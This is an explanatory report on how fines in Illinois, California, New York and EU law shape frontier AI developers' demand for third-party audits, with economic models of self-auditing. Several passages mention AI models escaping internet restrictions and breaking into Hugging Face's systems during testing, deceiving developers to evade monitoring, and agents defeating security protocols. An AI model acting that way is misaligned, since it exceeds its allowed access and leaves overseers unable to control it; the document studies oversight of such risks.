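# Mandatory penalties and the demand for third-party audits of frontier AI developers

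## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is

A third-party audit of an AI developer is an examination of the company's safety claims, systems and working practices by an independent body with access to non-public information. The auditor compares what it finds with stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own published rules. It then writes a report that outsiders can rely on without seeing the confidential material. Accounting firms do similar work on company accounts, but the practice is new for the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditing, in the paper's full sense of the term, did not exist at the end of 2025. The closest examples it found were a handful of early cases, including a review by the evaluation organisation METR of a risk report from the AI company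 Anthropic.

Lawmakers have since begun to require or reward such audits, and to fine companies that breach related duties. Whether those fines make a company more willing to hire an auditor depends on what the fines are for, who sees the auditor's findings, and what the company fears from giving an outsider access.

### Which companies, and which auditors

"Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. US state laws define it by computing power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Brundage and colleagues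 prefer a test of capability, which counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A company that nearly matched the leaders without exceeding the computing threshold would pass the capability test but fall outside the law.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three conventional types of audit according to who does the work. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner checks that the company is keeping to the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is engaged to do the work, usually to standards fixed beforehand. A consultant hired by the company may count as a third party but not as external oversight, because the company pays the bill. Journalists and academics who test AI products from outside have exposed serious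 faults, but by convention their work is not an audit.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) favours "assurance" because "audit" connotes punishment and compliance after the fact. Others reserve "audit" for checks against legal duties and call a check against a company's own standards a "review". A law that fines companies for lacking an "audit" therefore has to define the term.

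### How an audit differs from a test, an internal check and an inspection

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and may form part of an audit. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) listed it as one of five kinds of audit work, alongside checks on how a company designs its training runs, releases models, secures them and governs itself. In practice, most outside attention has gone to evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluators have tested versions of a model through an API, which lets outsiders send the model requests and read its replies.

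Testing a model's answers leaves out a good deal. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the models' answers could have shown that they were able to hack, but not whether OpenAI's staff were watching the agents properly, whether the barriers around them held, or who had the authority to stop the run. An auditor of the company would have to examine all of that.

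Internal audits can cover these things because employees have access to them. Their weakness is that the auditors work for the company they are auditing. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. Raji and colleagues point to Google researchers whom the company dismissed and blocked from publishing criticism of large language models.

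Government inspectors, by contrast, have public authority but often too few specialists. New York is adopting a form of government inspection. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes how a new state office and a research centre at Binghamton University will review the safety frameworks that large developers submit. Raji and colleagues would call some work of this kind a third-party audit too, since a regulator is independent of the company. The distinction is still useful because a regulator can impose consequences, while a private auditor can generally only report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want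 private firms to do the auditing and governments to set the standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, partly because governments struggle to keep the necessary experts and partly to avoid giving one institution all the power of oversight.

### What an auditor of a safety framework looks at

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will detect and manage catastrophic risks. Suppose that a framework contains this promise: before each release the company will test whether the model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and if it does, the company will hold the release until safeguards work. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the information that a reviewer could use into four kinds. Applied to that promise, they would look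 roughly like this:

- **Structural.** The published framework and the organisation chart. Does anyone in particular have the power to hold back a release?
- **Procedural.** Internal reports and system documentation. Did the team run the test on the model that the company released, or on an earlier version?
- **Operational.** Interviews with staff. Did anyone cut the testing short to meet a date?
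- **Technical.** Monitoring systems and code. Do the safeguards in the report actually run on the product?

A reviewer who examined only the structural level could finish quickly but would learn little beyond what the company intends to do. Examining each further level costs more and reveals more about the company.

An auditor needs something definite to check. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI's first safety framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and they warn that a review of very vague commitments can become mere box-ticking. They also distinguish a developer's compliance with its framework from the framework's adequacy. If a developer kept every promise in a weak framework, an auditor checking only compliance would have to report that the developer had complied. This distinction matters for the Illinois law, under which the auditor checks compliance.

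### Three penalties

A developer can be fined for having no audit, for making a false statement about safety, or for a violation that an auditor might have found, such as releasing a model without the tests its framework promises. The Illinois legislature put all three under the same caps, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which makes them easy to confuse. There is little reason to expect them to have the same effect on a developer's willingness to hire an auditor.

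The simplest penalty is a fine for having no audit. A developer will hire an auditor if the fine and the trouble that comes with it outweigh the fees, the staff time and the risk of letting outsiders see valuable secrets. But the fine alone gives the developer no reason to choose a thorough auditor over the cheapest one that satisfies the law.

A fine for the underlying violation can make a developer want an audit more or less. An auditor who finds a lapse early lets the developer correct it before a regulator or an accident exposes it, and that opportunity is worth more when the fine is larger. But the finding is also a written record, and Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence in later proceedings. A developer that already suspects it has broken the rules might therefore want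 an audit less as the fine goes up. Which effect is stronger depends heavily on how the law treats the findings. Some legal systems reduce the fine for violations that a firm found through an audit, disclosed and corrected (penalty remission), and some keep audit findings from being used as evidence against the firm (audit privilege).

The Illinois law fines developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A favourable audit before publication would presumably help to show both, so the fine should raise demand for audits among companies that make strong safety claims. However, making weaker claims is a cheaper way for them to avoid the fine. An unfavourable audit is also worse than none for a company that intends to keep making the claim, because it makes good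 faith much harder to argue.

For all three penalties, the expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A $1 million fine that a company would pay in one case out of ten has an expected penalty of $100,000. A $3 million fine that it would pay in one case out of fifty has an expected penalty of $60,000, so the larger fine is the weaker deterrent. The probability will usually differ between the three penalties even where the caps are identical. A missing audit is fairly easy to notice if the law requires the developer to publish the auditor's report. A skipped safety test inside the company may never be discovered unless an auditor finds it, so hiring an auditor changes the probability that the developer will be fined for the violation.

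### Voluntary and compelled demand

Demand for audits, in the economic sense, is developers' willingness to commission them. It is voluntary when a developer wants an audit that no law requires, whether to win customers, obtain insurance or find its own mistakes. It is compelled when the law requires the developer to be audited (an audit mandate).

A requirement to be audited is different from a duty that an audit can help a company show it has met. California has the second kind of rule. Its 2026 laws regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit can still help limit a company's legal liability for harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified external evaluators test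 their models, which is narrower than an audit of the company.

Some demand for audits falls between voluntary and compelled. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a White House statement, says that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. The accord is voluntary, but the companies made their promise to a government that could legislate instead, so it is not quite a customer's free choice.

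A company's support for a mandate also does not show that it would buy an audit on its own. OpenAI has endorsed a federal bill that would make independent audits compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Congress had passed no bills of this kind by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of American frontier AI rules. Brundage and colleagues give a reason why a developer might want a mandate but hesitate to buy an audit without one: audits cost money, and a company that pays for them when its rivals do not is at a disadvantage. Once a mandate is in force, the number of audits measures compliance and is weak evidence of how many companies would have wanted one.

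### Who wants audits and who pays

Many people besides the developer want the audit results. Regulators want to know whether companies obey the rules. Business customers and public agencies would rather rely on one shared assessment than each investigate a model themselves. Insurers need data about risks that some of them now refuse to cover, and investors want to know what they are investing in. Members of the public bear the harm if something goes wrong, but they have no contract that lets them ask questions. Homewood and colleagues add rival developers to this list, since some define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released.

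Few outsiders who want an audit can buy one themselves, because the developer controls access to everything the auditor needs to see. They can, however, press the developer to buy one. The usual result is the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many early assessments called "external" were hybrids in which the developer selected and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results.

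Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and that arrangement has had famous failures. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Because there are so few frontier developers, their auditors would be highly exposed to this problem. The Illinois law allows the developer to pay the auditor but does not allow the payment to depend on the result. In some sectors, such as nursing homes, public agencies do the inspections themselves instead.

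### Three questions and the evidence for them

No published study appears to measure how frontier developers respond to fines, so the evidence on whether heavier fines make them more willing to buy audits is indirect. It includes economic models of when a firm will look for its own violations, and studies of how industrial firms respond to environmental enforcement, where penalties and audits have coexisted for decades. It also includes records of how companies behaved under audit laws for hiring software and online platforms, and surveys of what people say they would do.

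Some developers have let outsiders in on terms that are partly public, which gives some direct evidence of how much the fear of exposing proprietary information holds developers back. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI's offices, seven questions agreed beforehand and no ability to query the main model involved. The paper also uses simulated audits to test how far extra data and computing power can make up for restricted access. Neither kind of evidence can easily separate a real concern for trade secrets from a wish to avoid scrutiny, since a company with either motive would ask for the same restrictions.

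The best evidence on what a mandatory audit regime must contain comes from comparisons with other fields. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, and found that all of them had some way to access confidential information and nearly all had specific standards to audit against. Audit laws already in force for other kinds of software show what companies do when these features are missing. An Illinois statute mandates audits of frontier developers, but there are no results yet because the first audits are not due until 2028.

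## What the laws require and how much they fine

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York have similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, but neither requires an independent audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

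Law firms disagree about what the Illinois auditor must check, which version of the report the state receives, and when the act's other duties begin. The act's text settles all three points, some of which affect how much risk an audit poses to a developer.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois, and from when

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, so a small laboratory inside a large technology group would meet it through the group's revenue. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In Mondaq's reading, it doesn't matter where a company is based as long as people in Illinois can use its models.

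A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The duty to have a safety framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would have very little conduct to judge against the framework. The first informative reports will probably come late in 2028 or in 2029.

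Most of the other duties, including transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, start a year earlier. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and none of the provisions on these three duties contains a later date. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* wrongly gives 1 January 2028 as the start for all three. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* correctly gives 2027 as the start of the act and 2028 as the start of certain obligations, including the audit.

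Because these requirements take effect at different times, a large developer that releases a new model in 2027 must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, even though Illinois will not require it to have a framework until 2028. Developers will presumably use the framework that California has required since January 2026.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which is less than the whole act but more than the safety framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the act's obligations generally, and so does National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits the audit to the framework requirements. The clause that the Illinois General Assembly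 passed refers to "the requirements of this Section", and section 10 contains the following duties:

- to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to review it every year;
- to publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- to send the state a regular summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that the company uses internally;
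- to make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework;
- to redact published documents only for the reasons that the act allows.

The auditor has no duty to check whether a company reports safety incidents, protects whistleblowers or registers with the state, because those requirements are in other sections. This boundary is awkward for incidents. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and section 10 requires the company to follow its framework, so an auditor would look at whether the company had an incident procedure and used it. The audit would not cover whether the company then told the state within 72 hours, as section 15 requires.

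The definition of an incident is also narrow, and the Hugging Face breach might not have met it. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

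"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

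Section 10 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of third parties to assess risks. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the act sets no standard for how good the approach must be. A company could presumably meet the third-party requirement by writing that it seldom uses third parties. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations, so the auditor must decide how large a lapse must be to include in the report.

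### The auditor's qualifications, independence and access

The act does not create a licence for auditors, but it requires them to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has used such specialists as contractors could apparently qualify. The audit must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. That phrase comes from financial auditing, which has extensive written standards, but nobody has yet written an equivalent set for frontier AI.

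To keep auditors independent, the act bans fees that depend on the audit's result and prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It does not stop an auditor from reviewing systems it helped design, or an individual auditor from negotiating for a job at the company during the audit. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work, so a reader could learn about some of these arrangements afterwards.

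The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. "Materials" most naturally means documents. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or tests on working systems, which Homewood and colleagues treat as separate levels of a review. An auditor could reasonably argue for interviews, because the report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to enforce the framework, and that is hard to judge from documents such as an organisation chart.

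In return, the developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These rules protect trade secrets, but a strict version would make the auditor's work harder to defend, because an auditor without notes could not easily show a sceptical regulator or an unhappy client what a finding was based on.

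### Who reads the report

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A further clause lets the two offices request access to the report, but only "with redactions", so *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* is wrong to say that the state gets the full report.

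The audit clause gives the state no right to unredacted audit reports or auditors' working papers. This is easy to misread because the act elsewhere exempts those documents from freedom of information requests if the state has them. Legislators evidently expected that the state might obtain them some other way, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the report would exist if a court ordered the company to produce it.

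A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It may not redact information merely to avoid embarrassment or a fine. The published version must describe what kind of information was removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. The developer makes the redactions itself, and the act does not assign anyone to check them. The Attorney General could sue over a document so heavily redacted that it no longer complied, but would have to judge that from the redacted copy.

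### What Illinois fines

Under section 25, the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to the caps of $1 million and $3 million. A large frontier developer can incur it in five ways:

- by failing to publish or send a document that the act requires;
- by making a prohibited false statement;
- by failing to have a third party carry out the audit;
- by failing to report a critical safety incident;
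- by failing to comply with its own safety framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the fines in section 25 apply only to *large* frontier developers. Section 25 also omits the whistleblower provisions, although the legislature separately extended the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover them.

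The act does not define what counts as one violation. If each year without an audit counts as one, a developer that refused to hire an auditor for five years would owe at most $13 million ($1 million for the first year and $3 million for each of the next four). The developer could also keep releasing models, because the act includes no power to block a release over a missing audit.

The legislature treated registration more strictly. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement about its identity, ownership and contacts. A developer that fails to file faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. That adds up to $365,000 a year, which is less than the cap for a missing audit, but it comes on top of the ban. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This should help outsiders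 work out which companies owe an audit, though the list would omit any company that should have filed but didn't.

An honest audit can expose the developer that pays for it to penalties. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its framework, and failing to do so is itself a violation that carries the same fine. The auditor must describe any material deviation from section 10, and the Attorney General automatically receives the report. The act provides neither penalty remission nor audit privilege. A court could treat prompt correction as a sign that the violation was less severe, but the developer has no guarantee that it would.

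The developer cannot lawfully decline the audit, but it can choose a less thorough auditor or write a framework with fewer checkable promises. The act penalises breaches of the developer's own framework, so a company can limit its exposure to fines by promising less.

The auditor faces no fine under the act for missing something or writing a misleading report. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results, which might expose them to liability under other laws.

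Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law on incident reporting instead of the state act, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Those audits would have to cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, which is more than the state's own audit clause requires on incidents. Congress could still override state law altogether.

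### California regulates auditors first

California has started regulating auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary class of state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which requires auditors to register.

To become an IVO, an auditor must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable methods for doing so. The agency must also consider the auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature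 on its methods, governance and funding, but need not report what it found at any particular company.

The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) offers a developer only a modest reward for a voluntary audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of that phrase unclear. Even without the act, a court might well have considered a serious audit when deciding whether a developer had been careful.

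Earlier drafts gave certified developers much more protection. The first version on AI made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated a claim by showing that its system held a certificate when the injury happened. The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Later versions removed the presumption, and the final act has only the sentence about relevance.

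Protection from lawsuits might have been a stronger reason to buy an audit voluntarily than the threat of a $1 million penalty, because damages for a serious injury, let alone a catastrophe, could exceed any of the American fines many times over. It might also have protected developers whose auditors had missed something. The legislature removed most of this incentive, and with it most of the risk of shielding such developers. Since the act contains no audit privilege, what remains could even discourage some companies from buying audits.

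AB 1405 contains the professional rules that the Illinois act lacks. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards.

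An AB 1405 audit report must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The same requirement would be useful in Illinois, where the report need only describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, but it does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their own professional standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General, but the act sets no fine.

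It is unclear whether an auditor carrying out an audit under Illinois law at an office in San Francisco would have to register in California. The controls a developer needs for its Illinois framework largely overlap with those required by California law, which suggests that the auditor would. But AB 1405 exempts any audit under another statute that became operative before AB 1405's own effective dates, and whether the Illinois law came first depends on which of the two laws' dates one compares.

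Newsom then tried to speed up the agency's work with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. The order cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working to defeat security protocols. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the auditor registry. Mondaq gives both dates for the registry, but December is more likely to be right because the two accounts share it. The ban on unregistered auditing still begins in 2029 because the statute sets that date.

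The order also asked national experts to consider a much stronger regime. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the proposals:

- a designated IVO on site at each frontier company to conduct regular audits and evaluations;
- verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already file;
- an emergency shutdown mechanism for frontier models, which an IVO would verify on an ongoing basis;
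- a wider definition of reportable incidents that would include loss of control, with the Hugging Face attack as the example.

State officials had until 16 November 2026 to submit recommendations. The legislature would have to act before any of these proposals could bind a developer. If it did, companies would have to choose from the voluntary class of auditors in SB 813.

### The audit clauses that legislators dropped

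California's legislature passed an audit mandate for frontier developers in August 2024, two years before Illinois did. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2026 if their models cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have fined auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations in their reports.

The bill capped a developer's fine at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If the computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury or property loss, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that lacked an audit but caused no such harm or threat would probably have faced a court order to get one.

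Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and size rather than by whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not single out the audit clause. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes his 2026 order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

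A summer 2025 draft of SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted that September, would also have required large developers to hire independent auditors annually from 2030. Legislators removed the mandate in early September, shortly before the final votes. Bill texts don't include reasons for deletions, but the most likely explanation is that technology companies had long argued that compulsory third-party audits were too burdensome. The long delay before the requirement would have started suggests that its supporters also doubted whether enough auditors existed. The enacted law has required developers to publish frameworks and report incidents since January 2026, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

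An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required annual third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. The bill still carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois legislature later adopted the reduced fines along with a third-party audit requirement.

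These deletions left a duty to disclose. The California and Illinois laws require large developers to state how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. This somewhat encourages companies that want to look careful to use outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

A Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of AI models every four months, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. The evaluations would be more frequent than the Illinois audit, but they would cover the models, not the company's conduct. Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

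### The European Union fines more, for different things

The European Union's AI Act contains no audit mandate for frontier developers, but its fines are far larger. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the European rules cover more models. *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* gives 10^25 as the threshold for all general-purpose models, but it is the threshold for presumed systemic risk.

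The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

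The requirement for external evaluation comes from the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they are meeting these duties. Signatories may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies.

Signing the code therefore creates demand for outside evaluation, although the law does not directly require companies to buy it. The threat of the 3% fine makes proof of compliance more valuable, and the code offers an accepted way to supply it. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This rewards some effort made in advance, though it falls short of penalty remission.

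The Commission, unlike any Illinois authority, can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a provider that refuses to give access to the model. An Illinois developer that obstructed its auditor would violate the audit clause too, but the Attorney General would have to argue that obstruction amounted to failing to have the required audit performed. The EU does require yearly audits of the largest online platforms, under its Digital Services Act.

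### The duties and fines side by side

| Law | Duty | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual third-party audit of a large developer | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2028 | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency reports, incident reports, no false statements | 1 January 2027 | The same, for large developers only |
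| Illinois, SB 315 | File a disclosure statement with the state | 1 January 2027 | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 813 | None for developers; IVOs are voluntary | IVO criteria due 1 May 2027 | None |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | None; loss of registration and referral to the Attorney General |
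| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the fines amount to

The Illinois fine is a fixed sum, so it matters less to larger developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, right at the threshold for the audit duty, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. For a company with $20 billion, the same fines are 0.005% and 0.015%.

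The EU's maximum fine grows with a company's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. That is 600 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation and 200 times the maximum for a later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million, so the EU's €15 million floor on the maximum would make little difference. The EU maximum for this smaller company is still at least 15 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

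These are maximums, and a regulator may impose much less. Comparing a fine with revenue can also understate its effect on a developer that spends more than it earns and is short of cash. Still, $1 million seems unlikely to weigh heavily in the decisions of a company with $20 billion in revenue. If such a company complies with the Illinois audit duty, it will probably do so for other reasons, such as protecting its reputation, maintaining its relations with government or expecting that a legislature would respond to open defiance with harsher measures.

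A developer with $20 billion in revenue that had no third-party audit would risk a fine of up to $1 million in Illinois the first time and nothing for that omission in Europe. It would risk $600 million in Europe for failing to evaluate its model, neglecting a systemic risk or denying the Commission's experts access. The European fine is therefore 600 times larger but doesn't create 600 times more pressure to buy an audit.

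## When a higher fine makes a firm buy an audit

Since the 1990s, some economists have studied how fines affect a firm's willingness to look for its own violations. Their models mostly concern environmental law and firms that inspect themselves. They suggest that a higher fine makes a firm more willing to buy an audit if the audit reduces the fine it can expect to pay, and less willing if the audit increases it.

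### Deterrence when the offender knows what it did

The usual starting point is *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Halving the chance of conviction while doubling the fine deters an offender who is indifferent to risk just as well, and it saves the state money, because detection requires inspectors and courts while a fine only transfers money. The cheapest way to deter such an offender is therefore a very large fine that the state rarely has to impose.

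An offender who dislikes risk reacts more to a given percentage rise in the fine than to the same percentage rise in the chance of conviction, while an offender who enjoys risk reacts more to the chance of conviction. Becker cited two studies of serious crime in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. It is unclear whether the boards of technology companies respond the same way.

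A legal cap on the fine also limits deterrence, because a regulator that has reached the cap can strengthen its threat only by finding more violations.

### A smaller fine for owning up

A regulator can find more violations by reducing the fine for offenders who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added this possibility to Becker's account. In its model, a violator confesses if the reduced fine is no larger than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. With a $3 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, the reduced fine can be at most $300,000, a 90% discount. In general, the discount has to be at least one minus the chance of detection, so a violation that the regulator would almost never find needs an almost complete discount.

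A discount for offenders who confess need not weaken deterrence, because they pay the same on average as before. The state no longer has to investigate them, and those who dislike risk can pay a certain fine instead of risking a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small, even where punishment was far from certain.

Kaplow and Shavell's model applies only to violators who know what they have done. They mention a firm that does not realise one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance, and such a firm has nothing to confess until it investigates. A frontier developer could easily be in the same position. Its managers may not know that a team ran the safety tests on an earlier version of the model, or that someone turned off a safeguard in one product. An audit could uncover such problems, but the managers must decide whether to commission one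 before they know what the auditor will find.

### Why a firm might prefer not to look

The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors had disclosed. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) recounts the case and adds that the department would never have known about the violations without the company's review. If the potential fine had been $10 million, a similar brewery would have had even more reason not to investigate its emissions.

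Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, had already argued that a heavier penalty for employees' crimes can lead a company to monitor its staff less. Monitoring deters some crimes, which spares the company their penalties, but it also uncovers crimes that would have stayed hidden, and the company has to pay for those. A heavier penalty increases both what the company saves and what it has to pay. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, Arlen's remedy was to make the penalty depend on how much effort the company put into monitoring.

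Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, extended this work to environmental harm. They compared strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it was, with rules that reduce liability for companies that run compliance programmes or report violations. In their account, the company's problem is that its employees may break the law without telling anyone. Pfaff and Sanchirico instead treat the firm as a single unit that does not know its own condition because the rules and its operations are so complicated. A frontier developer probably has both problems.

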